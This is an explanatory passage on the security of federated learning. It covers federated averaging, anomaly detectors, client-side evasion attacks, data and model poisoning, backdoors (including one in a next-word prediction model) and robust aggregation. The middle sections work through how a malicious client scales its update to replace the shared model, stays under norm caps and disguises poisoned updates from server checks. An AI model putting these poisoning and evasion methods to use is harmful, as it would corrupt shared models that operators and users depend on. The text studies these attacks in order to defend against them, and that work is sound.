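Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, name federated averaging, or FedAvg, as the most widely used way to combine the clients' work. A round goes like this:

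1. The server sends the current model to the clients, which here are the factories' edge servers.
2. Each client trains the model on its own recordings, often passing through them several times.
3. Each client sends back its update, which is the difference between the model it received and the one it ended with, and says how many recordings it used.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more recordings, and adds the result to the model.

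The new model then goes out to all the clients, and the next round begins. Let θ⁽ʳ⁾ be the parameters in round *r*, Δₖ the update from client *k*, nₖ the number of recordings it used and *n* the total for all clients. The server calculates

θ⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ʳ⁾ + Σ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Suppose three factories hold 100, 300 and 600 recordings, and their training changes one parameter by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted average is

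0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.20

so the server raises the parameter by 0.20. A plain average would have raised it by about 0.23. The server has to take the recording counts on trust, because it can't see the recordings.

Averaging works best when the factories' data are alike. If a vibration at 120 hertz means a worn bearing in one factory and normal operation in another, one update may raise a parameter by 0.3 while the other lowers it by 0.3. With equal weights, the updates cancel out and neither factory gets the change it needs. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, explain that differences between clients' data and noise in small local datasets make training slower and less stable. Longer local training reduces communication but lets the clients' models drift further apart between rounds.

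### Many phones or a few organisations

Federated systems come in two main forms. In a cross-device system, a company trains one model across thousands or millions of phones. Each phone has little data and takes part only occasionally, for example while it is charging. The best-known example is Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, on which Google announced in 2017 that it was testing the method. In a cross-silo system, a few organisations such as hospitals, banks or factories use their own servers and take part in nearly every round.

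The vibration supplier's project is cross-silo. The supplier can sign a contract with each factory and give it a cryptographic key, so an outsider can't easily join. A phone company can't vet millions of users, and one attacker may register many phones. But a single malicious phone among a million has almost no weight in the average, while one factory out of ten may have a tenth of the weight or more.

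Research papers are a poor guide to how many federated learning systems are in regular use. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues found that many earlier surveys ignored real-world applications. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most standard test datasets were not designed for federated learning, so researchers divide them artificially among simulated clients.

### What no longer leaves the factory

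Federated learning largely protects raw data. With no central database to steal or relabel, an intruder has to break into each factory separately, and someone who taps the network can't read the recordings because they never cross it.

Federated learning doesn't always reduce traffic, though. At 32 bits, the vibration model takes 1.2 megabytes, so a factory would upload 24 megabytes over 20 rounds and download about as much. That is far less than the 691 megabytes a day produced by a sensor taking 4,000 two-byte readings a second, but a supplier training a model centrally needs only labelled examples. If each example is a window of 1,024 readings, one model update is as large as 586 examples. A factory with a few hundred examples would send less data by uploading them once.

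The updates can also reveal something about the recordings. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn about data leaking from gradients, which contradicts the claim in their introduction to the method that updates contain no private or personal information. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, note that the server can inspect each client's update unless the system uses secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

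Federated learning doesn't authenticate a sensor's readings, so even an uncompromised edge server in a factory will compute an update from false measurements. It also doesn't protect the model file in a sensor from copying or tampering. It makes signing the model more work, because the aggregation server produces a new model every round and each client should verify it before use.

### Learning to detect attacks together

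Federated learning may help organisations defend themselves by letting them train a shared attack detector. *Federated Learning Based Distributed Localization of False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) makes this case for electricity companies. An attacker can inject forged measurements into a power grid's control systems, and machine learning can help find the forgeries. The companies may not want to share confidential power data, but they can train a detector together by exchanging only its parameters.

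If two companies have records of different kinds of attack, a model they train together may recognise both kinds. It won't necessarily recognise an attack that neither company has seen. To do that, it has to learn what normal data look like and flag anything that differs.

How much worse joint training performs than training on pooled data depends heavily on how different the participants are. In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) trained the same simple detector both ways. They divided two public datasets of attacks on connected devices among eight simulated clients and gave two more clients records from medical devices. The detector was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and it flagged an anomaly when that probability reached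 0.5.

| Training | Anomalies caught (recall) | Anomalies missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 99.3% | 101 | 484 | 0.995 |
| Federated | 53.0% | 7,246 | 14 | 0.995 |

The federated detector missed almost half of the 15,420 anomalies in the test set. It caught 91.7% of the anomalies among the other devices but only 29.0% of those in the medical data, where about 95% of test records were anomalies. Judging by the test sets, the two medical clients held roughly 44% of the data, so they weren't too small to influence the average.

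Longer training made the results worse. In each of the first four rounds, the federated detector caught at least 99.1% of anomalies, about as many as the central one. After that, its performance fluctuated, and in round 19 it caught only 0.3% of the medical anomalies. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues took their main results from round 20, when training ended. A server with a small labelled test set of its own could have kept the model from round 4.

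### How a good ranking can miss attacks

The federated detector's AUC was as high as the central one's because AUC measures the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal record, not the number of attacks caught. This probability does not depend on the threshold.

Suppose a detector gives three attacks the scores 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40, and two normal records the scores 0.10 and 0.05. The attack has the higher score in all six pairs of an attack and a normal record, so the AUC is 6/6 = 1, the best possible. But with a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports only the first attack. A threshold of 0.25 would catch all three without a false alarm.

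Averaging can easily shift the scores, because clients with few anomalies pull the model towards lower probabilities and clients with many pull it towards higher ones. The averaged model may still rank the records almost correctly but score most of one client's anomalies below 0.5.

Recalibration converts the scores into better probabilities after training. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues used Platt scaling, which replaces a score *s* with

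p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

and chooses *a* and *b* to fit a set of labelled examples. In the example above, *a* = 10 and *b* = −2.5 would turn the score of 0.40 into a probability of 0.82. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the records stays the same, so for the final decision the formula only moves the threshold. Here a probability of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 0.25.

On the whole test set, recalibration raised recall from 53.0% to 99.9%, and 94.9% of the alarms were still correct. On the medical data, missed anomalies fell from 6,753 to 98, but the detector now misclassified most normal records. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of anomalies and normal records it gets right, fell from 0.645 to 0.607. Since it caught 99.0% of the anomalies, it must have judged only about 22% of the normal records correctly, raising false alarms on roughly 380 out of 490.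 A detector that called every medical record an anomaly would have had 100% recall and 95.1% of its alarms correct, close to the 99.0% and 96.1% achieved after recalibration.

Recalibration worked much better on the other devices, where recall rose from 91.7% to 99.5% and balanced accuracy from 0.957 to 0.977. It therefore seems worth doing, preferably with a separate threshold for each site, but every site needs labelled examples that it didn't use for training. A lower threshold can't fix a poor ranking, and on the medical data alone the AUC was 0.940, well below the overall 0.995. Averaging had also changed which inputs contributed most to the medical detector's scores. Mean systolic blood pressure fell from 12th place to 30th, while some network traffic features rose.

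The study has weaknesses that make its exact numbers doubtful. It lists 113 records in total for one client but tests the detector on 3,049 records from that client. One input type is the proportion of anomalous events in a record. If that proportion comes from the labels, the detector receives information about the correct classification that a working system wouldn't have. Overall recall after recalibration is also higher than recall for either group of devices, which is impossible with a single set of predictions, so the researchers probably fitted separate corrections.

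They suggest FedProx as a remedy, but didn't test it. This method adds a penalty to each client's training error that grows as its parameters move away from the shared model:

L(θ) + (μ/2) · ‖θ − θ⁽ʳ⁾‖²

A larger μ keeps the clients' models closer together. It might have prevented the collapse in round 19, but too large a value would stop the medical clients from learning what is specific to their data.

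*Fed-DTCN*, a 2026 design for detecting attacks on connected devices, gives each client two encoders, which turn raw data into a compact description. The clients share one encoder, which learns the normal behaviour they have in common, and each keeps the other to itself to learn its own peculiarities. The detector's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was nearly 96% on known attacks even when the clients had very different mixtures of labels. The federated detector of Robalino-Díaz and colleagues had an F1 score of 69%.

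On attacks absent from training, *Fed-DTCN* achieved F1 scores above 95% and recall above 97%, even when some clients had far more data than others. A baseline trained on labelled attacks failed badly in the same tests. The two studies use different data, so their scores don't show which design is better. But the private encoder could plausibly explain the difference, because it lets clients share what they have in common without all having to use the same description of normal behaviour.

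### Adversarial training on many devices

Adversarial training also works without a central dataset. Each client uses its current copy of the model to alter some of its own recordings, then trains on both the altered and the original ones. The server averages the updates as usual. The model may learn to resist attacks on kinds of data that no single factory has.

The extra computing now falls on the clients. A client that runs ten-step attacks on half its recordings needs about six times as many gradient calculations, so a ten-minute training session would take about an hour. An edge server could do that overnight, but few small sensors could. The client can save time by reusing its crafted recordings for several rounds, though they become less effective as the model changes.

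Uneven data further weaken adversarial training in federated learning. Each client trains the model to resist attacks on its own kinds of recordings, and averaging may preserve only part of what each one learned. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured the results on CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 40 clients. Their attacks altered each picture in ten steps and kept the Euclidean distance from the original to at most 4.5. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, this allows a change of about 0.08 to each.

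Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 2% to 77% when the attacker was an outsider who had trained a similar model separately, though accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93% to 80%. When the attacker was another client, accuracy under attack rose only from 0% to 30%.

### Why every client knows the model

An outsider usually has to steal or imitate a model before calculating an attack, but a FedAvg client receives the real parameters in every round. This makes every participant a white-box attacker in the looser sense of the term. Because clients use the same model, each can calculate exactly how each input value affects another client's prediction.

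The client doesn't need a tool like REOM to calculate gradients, because it already has the training software. The server can't detect the attack, because the client can compute it on its own machine after training ends. Kim and colleagues give the example of a spammer who joins the training of a shared spam filter, then tests messages on their own copy until one gets through.

In the factories, an attacker who controls a participating client doesn't need to copy the model out of a sensor, because federated training sends every participant the new version each round. Adversarial training can't remove this advantage, because the attacking client receives the hardened model too.

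### Giving each client a slightly different model

Clients are harder to attack from inside the group if their models differ. Kim and colleagues tested this with personalised federated learning, in which the clients learn together but end up with different models. They used a method called FedEM with three shared component models. Each client *c* combines the components with its own weights:

h_c = π_c1 · h₁ + π_c2 · h₂ + π_c3 · h₃

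One factory might weight the components 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. An attacker in the first factory knows the components but not the second factory's exact weights. The researchers' own method, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to FedEM. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Ordinary pictures | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
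| FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Clients that trained alone lost almost no accuracy to attacks, but only because their models were so poor to begin with. Among the federated methods, pFedDef was the most accurate against another client's attack, at 48% compared with 30% for ordinary federated adversarial training.

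That protection was expensive on CIFAR-10. pFedDef was 14 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures and 15 points less accurate against outsiders. If the share of inputs that come from attackers inside the group is *q* and the rest are ordinary, the two methods are equally accurate when

0.66(1 − q) + 0.48q = 0.80(1 − q) + 0.30q

which gives *q* = 0.44. By this measure, pFedDef is better only when more than 44% of inputs are attacks. An operator might still choose it if a successful attack costs much more than an ordinary mistake.

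pFedDef looked considerably better on other data. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, both methods were 78% accurate on ordinary pictures, but pFedDef raised accuracy under another client's attack from 18% to 35%. In a test on fake news, pFedDef did better on ordinary articles as well, with 79% accuracy against 61%. However, clients in that test had little reason to join a federation, because they did almost as well on their own, with 79% accuracy on ordinary articles and 48% under another client's attack, compared with 52% for pFedDef.

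Several clients can also work together by averaging their attacks. This did more damage to FedEM, but pFedDef still resisted the attacks well. Adversarial training had made the clients' models differ more, which makes an attack on one less likely to work on another. All of these tests used gradient-based attacks that count any wrong answer as a success, so they don't show how well pFedDef would resist an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer.

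pFedDef needs considerably more memory and computing power than FedAvg. With three components, the 300-kilobyte vibration model would grow to about 900 kilobytes and barely fit on a board with 1 megabyte of storage. Some clients may also be too weak to craft attacks for training. pFedDef partly compensates by having stronger clients with similar data craft more, which improved resistance most when few clients had computing power to spare.

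Each client can instead train the shared model a little longer on its own data after the federated rounds end, which takes less computation. Kim and colleagues found that this could make ordinary federated adversarial training about as resistant as pFedDef. Too much extra training reduced accuracy because the models began to fit the peculiarities of each client's small dataset.

### Hiding the first layers from the client

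Another approach keeps one shared model but hides part of it from the clients that run it. Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023), in *Pelta*, propose putting the first layers in a trusted execution environment such as TrustZone. To attack the model, a client has to trace the error back through every layer to the input. Suppose the first layer multiplies an input *x* by *w* to produce *u*. The slope the attacker needs is

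∂L/∂x = w · ∂L/∂u

If the visible part of the model shows that ∂L/∂u is 2 and the hidden *w* is −0.3, the slope is −0.6, so lowering *x* increases the error. Without knowing *w*, the attacker can't tell whether to raise or lower *x*.

Hiding only a middle layer would be useless during training, because the client has to send correct gradients back past it to train the earlier layers and could use those gradients to work out how to change the input. Hiding the first layers also takes little memory, which matters because TrustZone may offer only about 30 megabytes, while the large image models in question often exceed 500.

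Queyrut and colleagues tested the shield on CIFAR-10 with two large models, choosing one at random for each picture. Crafted inputs rarely fool both models because their structures are very different. An attack designed to defeat such pairs cut accuracy from 99.3% to 27.2% without the shield but only to 98.8% with it, about the same as under random noise. The layers hidden by the shield needed up to 28.96 megabytes for both models combined, though they made up less than 1% of either model.

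The shield had to cover both models. When it covered only one, the attacker concentrated on the other, and the pair's accuracy fell to between 46% and 50%.

The 98.8% figure probably overstates the protection, because the attacker took only ten steps and replaced the hidden calculation with a randomly chosen one. A more patient attacker could train a substitute for the first layers, or copy them from a public model if the developers had started with one. The researchers list both possibilities as future work. They simulated the shield by withholding information from the attacker, and they didn't measure how much it would slow a real device.

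A second paper on the system, *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), acknowledges that the shield does not defend against black-box attacks. This is a serious limitation in a federation, because a client can query its own copy of the model as often as it likes and attack it through an imitation, as in *Breaking TinyML*. Like quantisation, the shield hides useful gradients but does not remove the inputs that fool the model. The server would also have to encrypt the hidden parameters and send them directly to the protected hardware, because a client that could read them could restore the missing step.

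### When an attacker takes part in adversarial training

A malicious client can use the same crafted inputs to damage the shared model. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers*, Wang, Sahay and colleagues (2023) studied models that recognise how a radio signal encodes its data. In the attack, some clients alter all their training signals with one-step or iterated attacks, keep the correct labels and train on the result. Their models fit the altered signals so closely that they become worse at recognising normal ones, and averaging them with the other clients' models passes the damage to the shared model.

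This closely resembles adversarial training, in which an honest client also trains on altered signals with correct labels, but keeps the changes within an agreed limit and includes normal signals. The server can't see either client's data, so it has to judge the updates by their effects.

In the defence proposed by Wang and colleagues, the server tests every client's model on a small set of signals it holds and excludes those that perform too badly. It lowers the required accuracy when the models differ widely, so that honest clients with noisy signals can stay in. The final model was 74.1% accurate with even data and 62.5% with uneven data, compared with 52.1% and 39.2% for existing defences when they lacked advance information such as the number of attackers. However, the server must collect and protect a small central store of data. The method also protects only against the attack on training.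 A client could still use the finished classifier to craft a signal that fools another client's copy.

*Novel Evasion Attacks Against Adversarial Training Defense for Smart Grid Federated Learning*, by Bondok, Mahmoud and colleagues, considers electricity customers who commit fraud by tampering with their smart meters. Electricity companies can jointly train a model to recognise false consumption data and harden it against evasion with adversarial training. But a dishonest participant may know how the others craft their training examples and choose a different method.

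*Securing Smart Grid Federated Learning Against Advanced Evasion* reports that this mismatch made attacks much more successful in tests on real consumption data. The paper proposes a defence that combines adversarial training with several models and a filter based on median values. A false reading then has to fool more than one model, some of which may not share the weakness it was designed to exploit. The companies also need to test the detector with attacks that none of them used in training, because familiar attacks would not reveal the gap that a dishonest participant looks for.

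## What can a compromised device do to a federated model?

A compromised client can damage a federated model without breaking into any other device, because averaging includes its update in the model all clients share.

### Why the server can't check the data behind an update

The supplier can't use a factory's update to check its recordings or labels, because many different sets of labelled recordings could have produced the same numbers. Suppose three recordings would move a parameter by 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. The update would contain their average, 0.1, which is the same as for three recordings that would each move the parameter by 0.1.

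An unusual update doesn't prove that a factory is cheating, because an honest factory with unusual pumps will also send unusual updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that federated systems then did not verify that clients had trained correctly. Attestation could show the server that a client runs the approved training software, but that software would still learn from any labels an employee had entered, including false ones.

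### Corrupted data or an invented update

In data poisoning, the client follows the training procedure but uses corrupted data, such as recordings of worn bearings labelled "normal". In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send any numbers, change the training procedure, and adapt the attack from one round to the next.

Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning because training limits what bad data can do. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1. An attacker who writes the update directly can enter a slope of 50, which no training data could produce.

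Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared model poisoning with data poisoning on a model that predicts the next word, with 80,000 participants. They tried to make the model complete certain sentences with a word they chose. Model poisoning succeeded half the time with 8 compromised participants, while data poisoning needed 400 to match that rate.

In *PoiCGAN*, however, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) consider data poisoning far more practical than model poisoning, which takes more resources and depends on extensive control of the client. They attacked models that inspect industrial products for defects. They trained an image generator on deliberately mismatched pictures and labels until it produced pictures of one class labelled as another. They report that accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%, but a loss near that limit could well alert a manufacturer.

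A few dishonest clients can do more harm through data poisoning than a larger number can, if the few hold more of the targeted data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, trained a model to recognise sketches with ten simulated clients, some of which relabelled their circles as doughnuts. The final model mistook 12.6% of circles for doughnuts when three clients were malicious, but only 0.6%, the same as with no attack, when five were. The three clients happened to hold 64.3% of all the circles used for training, while the five held only 21.4%. In the factories, one firm that owns most of the recordings of a rare fault could do more harm than several firms that own none.

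### General damage and backdoors

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a competitor could profit from even a small drop in accuracy. If an attack holds a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, the company training the model may never find out, because it has no undamaged version for comparison.

A malicious client can instead plant a backdoor, with a trigger like the knocks on the vibration sensor's housing. Perifanis and Pavlidis used a small white mark in the corner of a sketch. With three of the ten clients malicious, the mark made the model classify 21.9% of sketches of other things as doughnuts, while accuracy on unmarked sketches fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The success rate was still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds. The clients retrained only the model's last layer, which made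 the attack harder because the earlier layers couldn't learn to detect the mark.

A trigger can also be something that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor and give the example of an image model that classifies every car with a racing stripe as a bird. They also describe an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. An evasion attack would require altering hundreds of billboards, while a backdoor would make every car with the shared model misclassify the unaltered advertisement.

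A pump manufacturer could use the same method to hide its product's defects. If it took part in the factories' training, it could teach the model to classify worn bearings in its own brand of pump as normal until the warranty ran out, without needing physical access to any sensor.

### How one client can overrule nine

Suppose ten clients have equal weight and nine honestly send an update of 0.1 for some parameter. The tenth wants the average to be −0.5, so it has to send a value *x* for which

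(9 × 0.1 + x) / 10 = −0.5

which gives *x* = −5 − 0.9 = −5.9. If it sent −0.5 instead, the average would be 0.04, and the parameter would still move in the direction that the honest clients wanted. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (2022) makes the same point about whole models: averaging dilutes an unscaled backdoor, and the shared model soon forgets it.

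The attacker can do this for every parameter at once and replace the shared model with one of its own. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) gives the update as

Δ = β(w* − w)

where *w* is the current model, *w** is the model the attacker wants and β is the scaling factor, here 10. The attacker doesn't need to know what the others will send. With β = 10 and a desired change of −0.5, it sends −5 and the average becomes −0.41. Late in training, honest updates are much smaller. If each is 0.01, the same −5 produces an average of −0.491, almost exactly the target. In tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a single attacker in a single round could make the shared model perform the backdoor task with 100% accuracy.

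Where the server weights clients by their number of recordings, an attacker can also lie about that number. Suppose the nine honest factories have 100 recordings each and the tenth claims to have 2,700. It then has three quarters of the weight, and an update of −0.7 is enough:

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × (−0.7) = −0.5

The supplier could prevent this by capping the number of recordings that any factory may claim.

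### How attackers stay inconspicuous

An update of −5.9 stands out among values of 0.1. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes such replacement of the model as less realistic than sending milder backdoored updates over several rounds. A server can also shrink every update that exceeds a fixed size. If the limit is 0.2, the tenth client's update shrinks from −5.9 to −0.2, and the average is 0.07.

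An attacker who expects a cap can keep the update small enough during training to stay under it after scaling, as *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* describes. With a cap of 0.2 and a scaling factor of 10, the change before scaling can be at most 0.02 per round. In the example, this attacker would never reach −0.5, because the nine honest clients together raise the parameter by 0.09 in each round. An attacker who stays under the cap therefore needs changes that the honest clients' training would not undo.

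Bagdasaryan and colleagues made concealment part of the training itself. Their attacker minimises

α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

where L_class is the model's error on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, and L_ano measures how abnormal the model would look to the server's detector. A lower α gives a less conspicuous model, usually with a weaker backdoor.

An attacker who can't see other clients' updates has to guess what looks normal. In April 2026, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, in *XFED*, showed how to estimate this from the shared models that the server sends out. The device records how far a parameter moved in recent rounds, say 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. The median is 0.11, and the median distance from it is 0.01. The attack allows itself a deviation of

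μ = 0.11 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.15

Suppose honest training would raise the parameter from 0.43 to 0.53. The device subtracts 0.15 and returns 0.38, which is an update of −0.05 instead of 0.1. This is much harder to notice than −5.9, but it has much less effect. With one such client among ten, the average update falls only from 0.1 to 0.085. An attacker who wants to cause general damage unnoticed needs either many rounds or many clients.

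### What happens after the attacker leaves

Training on honest data corrects a parameter when it causes errors on that data. If three knocks on the housing trigger a backdoor and no honest factory has recorded them, the backdoor causes no errors on honest data, so training doesn't directly correct it. It fades only because later updates happen to change the parameters it depends on.

How quickly a backdoor fades after the malicious clients leave depends on the attack. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part in the first 400 rounds of training on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 images and then left. The server used a defence called FLAME throughout. Two older kinds of backdoor gradually weakened, but the paper's own, which adjusts the trigger during training, remained highly effective.

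*SPA* (2025) describes an even longer test, in which three malicious clients attacked only between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. Over 900 rounds later, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. The attack makes the network represent pictures with the trigger similarly to pictures of the target class, so the backdoor conflicts less with honest clients' updates. However, the server had no defence in this test.

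Attackers can plant a backdoor without taking part in every training round. *STAIN-FL* (2026) compares continuous and occasional attacks on surveillance models. At their peak, continuous attacks triggered the backdoor 77.1% of the time under ordinary averaging, compared with 56.7% for occasional ones. The occasional attacks were particularly hard to detect, and later honest training did not reliably remove the backdoor.

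Excluding a dishonest factory therefore may not repair the model. The safest remedy is to return to a version from before the factory joined and retrain without it. The supplier can do that only if it has kept the old version and knows when the attack began.

### How many devices can an attacker control?

Researchers disagree most about how many clients a real attacker could compromise. Many earlier studies assumed 20% or more. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that such a share was absurd for a large phone service. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to have 25% of the clients.

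They judged that an attacker might realistically corrupt the data on up to 0.1% of clients, or take over the software on up to 0.01%. For the keyboard, 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into the phones' software, avoid Google's abuse checks and keep up with changes to the training code. Anyone with that much control could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

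Random selection further reduces the attacker's influence. If the server chooses 50 clients per round and 0.01% are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

or about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks at the fractions they considered realistic, with plain averaging and no defence. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Dataset | No attack | Bad data on 0.1% of clients | Invented updates from 0.01% |
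|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust, which is hard to accept for invented updates. They say themselves that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a real service, yet two of the losses in the last column are 9 and 10 points. (Elsewhere they put the loss on FEMNIST at about 2 points, so the exact size is uncertain.)

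Their case for simple defences is much stronger. When the server capped the size of each update, no attack at these fractions reduced accuracy by more than 1 point. Limiting how much data each client could use also made data poisoning almost harmless. They concluded that large services had little need for the more complicated and resource-intensive defences in the research literature.

The study covered only untargeted attacks, so its results don't cover backdoors. Just 8 of 80,000 participants, or 0.01%, planted a backdoor in the word predictor. A fraction too small to do much general damage may therefore be enough to plant a backdoor, at least when the server doesn't cap updates.

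### What XFED changes

Mouri and colleagues accept that coordinating hundreds of thousands of hacked phones is impractical, since a central command server is expensive and easy to discover. In their attack, malware spreads once and each infected device then works alone. The device trains honestly, estimates a safe deviation from past models and sends the altered result.

One test of the attack used the Purchase data and 10,000 simulated clients, with the server choosing 1% of them in each round. Between 1% and 30% of the clients were malicious. With 20% malicious, the attack reduced accuracy under plain averaging by 70.7 points, from 75.1% to 4.4%. Against a filtering rule called SignGuard, the loss was about 22 points with 5% malicious clients and 73 points with 20%. The most effective defence, FLTrust, limited the loss with 20% malicious clients to 2.9 points, but it requires the server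 to have some clean data of its own.

| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clients | 1,000 to 34,000 | 10,000, and 50,000 in a second test |
| Clients chosen per round | 25 to 50 | 100, and 500 in the second test |
| Malicious clients | 0.01% or 0.1% considered realistic | 1% to 30%, usually 20% |
| Data | Uneven | Even in the 10,000-client test |
| Coordination between attackers | Allowed | None |

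These results don't refute the 2021 study, because even the lowest fraction of malicious clients that Mouri and colleagues tested is a hundred times the one Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for invented updates. With 1% malicious clients and 100 chosen per round, 63% of rounds include an attacker, and at 20% an average round includes 20 attackers. Mouri and colleagues dispute that averaging alone protects real systems, but they show it failing only at fractions that Shejwalkar and colleagues had already called unrealistic. They also didn't test the simple cap on update size that the earlier study recommended. The closest method they tested combines a cap with grouping similar updates.

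XFED removes the need for compromised devices to coordinate, but an attacker must still infect them. For the keyboard, 1% of devices would be 10 million phones. Mouri and colleagues cite malware such as Triada and Joker as evidence that silent infection on a large scale is possible. That is a fair objection to estimates based on buying phones for $25 each, but the malware would also need enough control to alter training.

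The attack also needs a series of recent versions of the shared model. By default it uses the last eight changes between versions, though four worked about as well. In the simulation, each client had a 1% chance of being chosen in each of 500 rounds, so an average client would take part five times. If the server sends the model only to the clients it has chosen, most infected phones would see a few versions about 100 rounds apart and could badly misjudge how large a change looks normal.

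### Smaller fleets and fake clients

The fractions in the 2021 study apply best to services with millions of users. If a manufacturer has sold 5,000 cameras that train a model together, 0.01% is half a camera, and an attacker who wants 1% can buy 50. A single firmware flaw could give the attacker control of far more, because the cameras all run the same software.

One dishonest factory in ten also far exceeds those fractions, but Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely when the participants are organisations, because organisations have contracts, professional IT staff and a lot to lose. This is reasonable for a group of hospitals, but less reassuring when the participants compete with one another. A contract also helps only if somebody can prove who sent the harmful update.

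An attacker may also create fake clients. Mouri and colleagues describe two such attacks, MPAF and PoisonedFL, in which the attacker can run many fake clients on emulators at low cost. In MPAF, every fake client pulls the shared model towards the same inaccurate model. PoisonedFL keeps the direction of its updates consistent from round to round so that their effects don't cancel out.

To make up a share *f* of all clients, an attacker facing *N* real ones needs

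F = fN / (1 − f)

fake ones. For 20% of the camera network, that is 0.2 × 5,000 / 0.8 = 1,250. For a service with a billion real users, it is 250 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients by assumption and say that a provider who can't keep out millions of them should fix that before using federated learning. The manufacturer could do so by giving each camera its own key in protected hardware, though this wouldn't stop an attacker who buys real cameras.

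### Listening to the neighbours

Devices that send their updates by radio can give an attacker information that XFED has to guess. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Undermining Federated Learning Accuracy in EdgeIoT via Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, designed an attack for such networks. It works as follows:

1. A malicious device that is authorised to take part overhears the updates its neighbours send to the server.
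2. It represents them as a graph, in which each update is a point and the connections show how similar the updates are.
3. A neural network called a graph auto-encoder compresses the graph and rebuilds it with altered connections.
4. The device combines the altered graph with the features of the honest updates to make an update of its own. It aims to increase the shared model's error as much as possible while staying within a set distance of every honest update.

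The attacker doesn't need any training data. In the main test, five honest and two malicious devices trained for 100 rounds. Accuracy fluctuated between 50% and 70% on CIFAR-10 and between 50% and 80% on pictures of clothing. These ranges show that training was unstable, but not how much the attack reduced accuracy.

Two malicious devices out of seven make up 29% of the network, far more than anyone expects in a large phone service. In a small group of sensors around one gateway, an attacker could reach that share by compromising just two devices. Encrypting the updates would stop the malicious devices from reading their neighbours' messages. They could still send harmful updates, but would have to estimate what a normal update looks like in some other way.

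### Has anyone attacked a deployed system?

These studies all rely on simulations or experiments, and none documents an attack on a federated system in regular use. Mouri and colleagues describe step by step how malware could poison Google's keyboard, but they present this as hypothetical, and the real malware they cite had other purposes.

Such an attack may still have happened. A company might blame a small loss of accuracy on a change in its users' data, and might never notice a backdoor. A company that did discover an attack might choose not to disclose it.

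## Can the server recognise and discard harmful updates?

The server can't inspect a factory's recordings, but it can compare the factory's update with the others. An update of −5.9 among nine of 0.1 is easy to spot. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. However, this rule can also suppress updates from honest factories whose machines are unusual.

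Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single malicious client can defeat any average whose weights are non-zero and fixed in advance. Researchers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction.

### Clipping, median and trimmed mean

Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit *M* and keeps its direction:

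Δ′ = Δ · min(1, M / ‖Δ‖)

The length ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all parameters. In the earlier example, a limit of 0.2 shrinks −5.9 to −0.2 and gives an average of 0.07.

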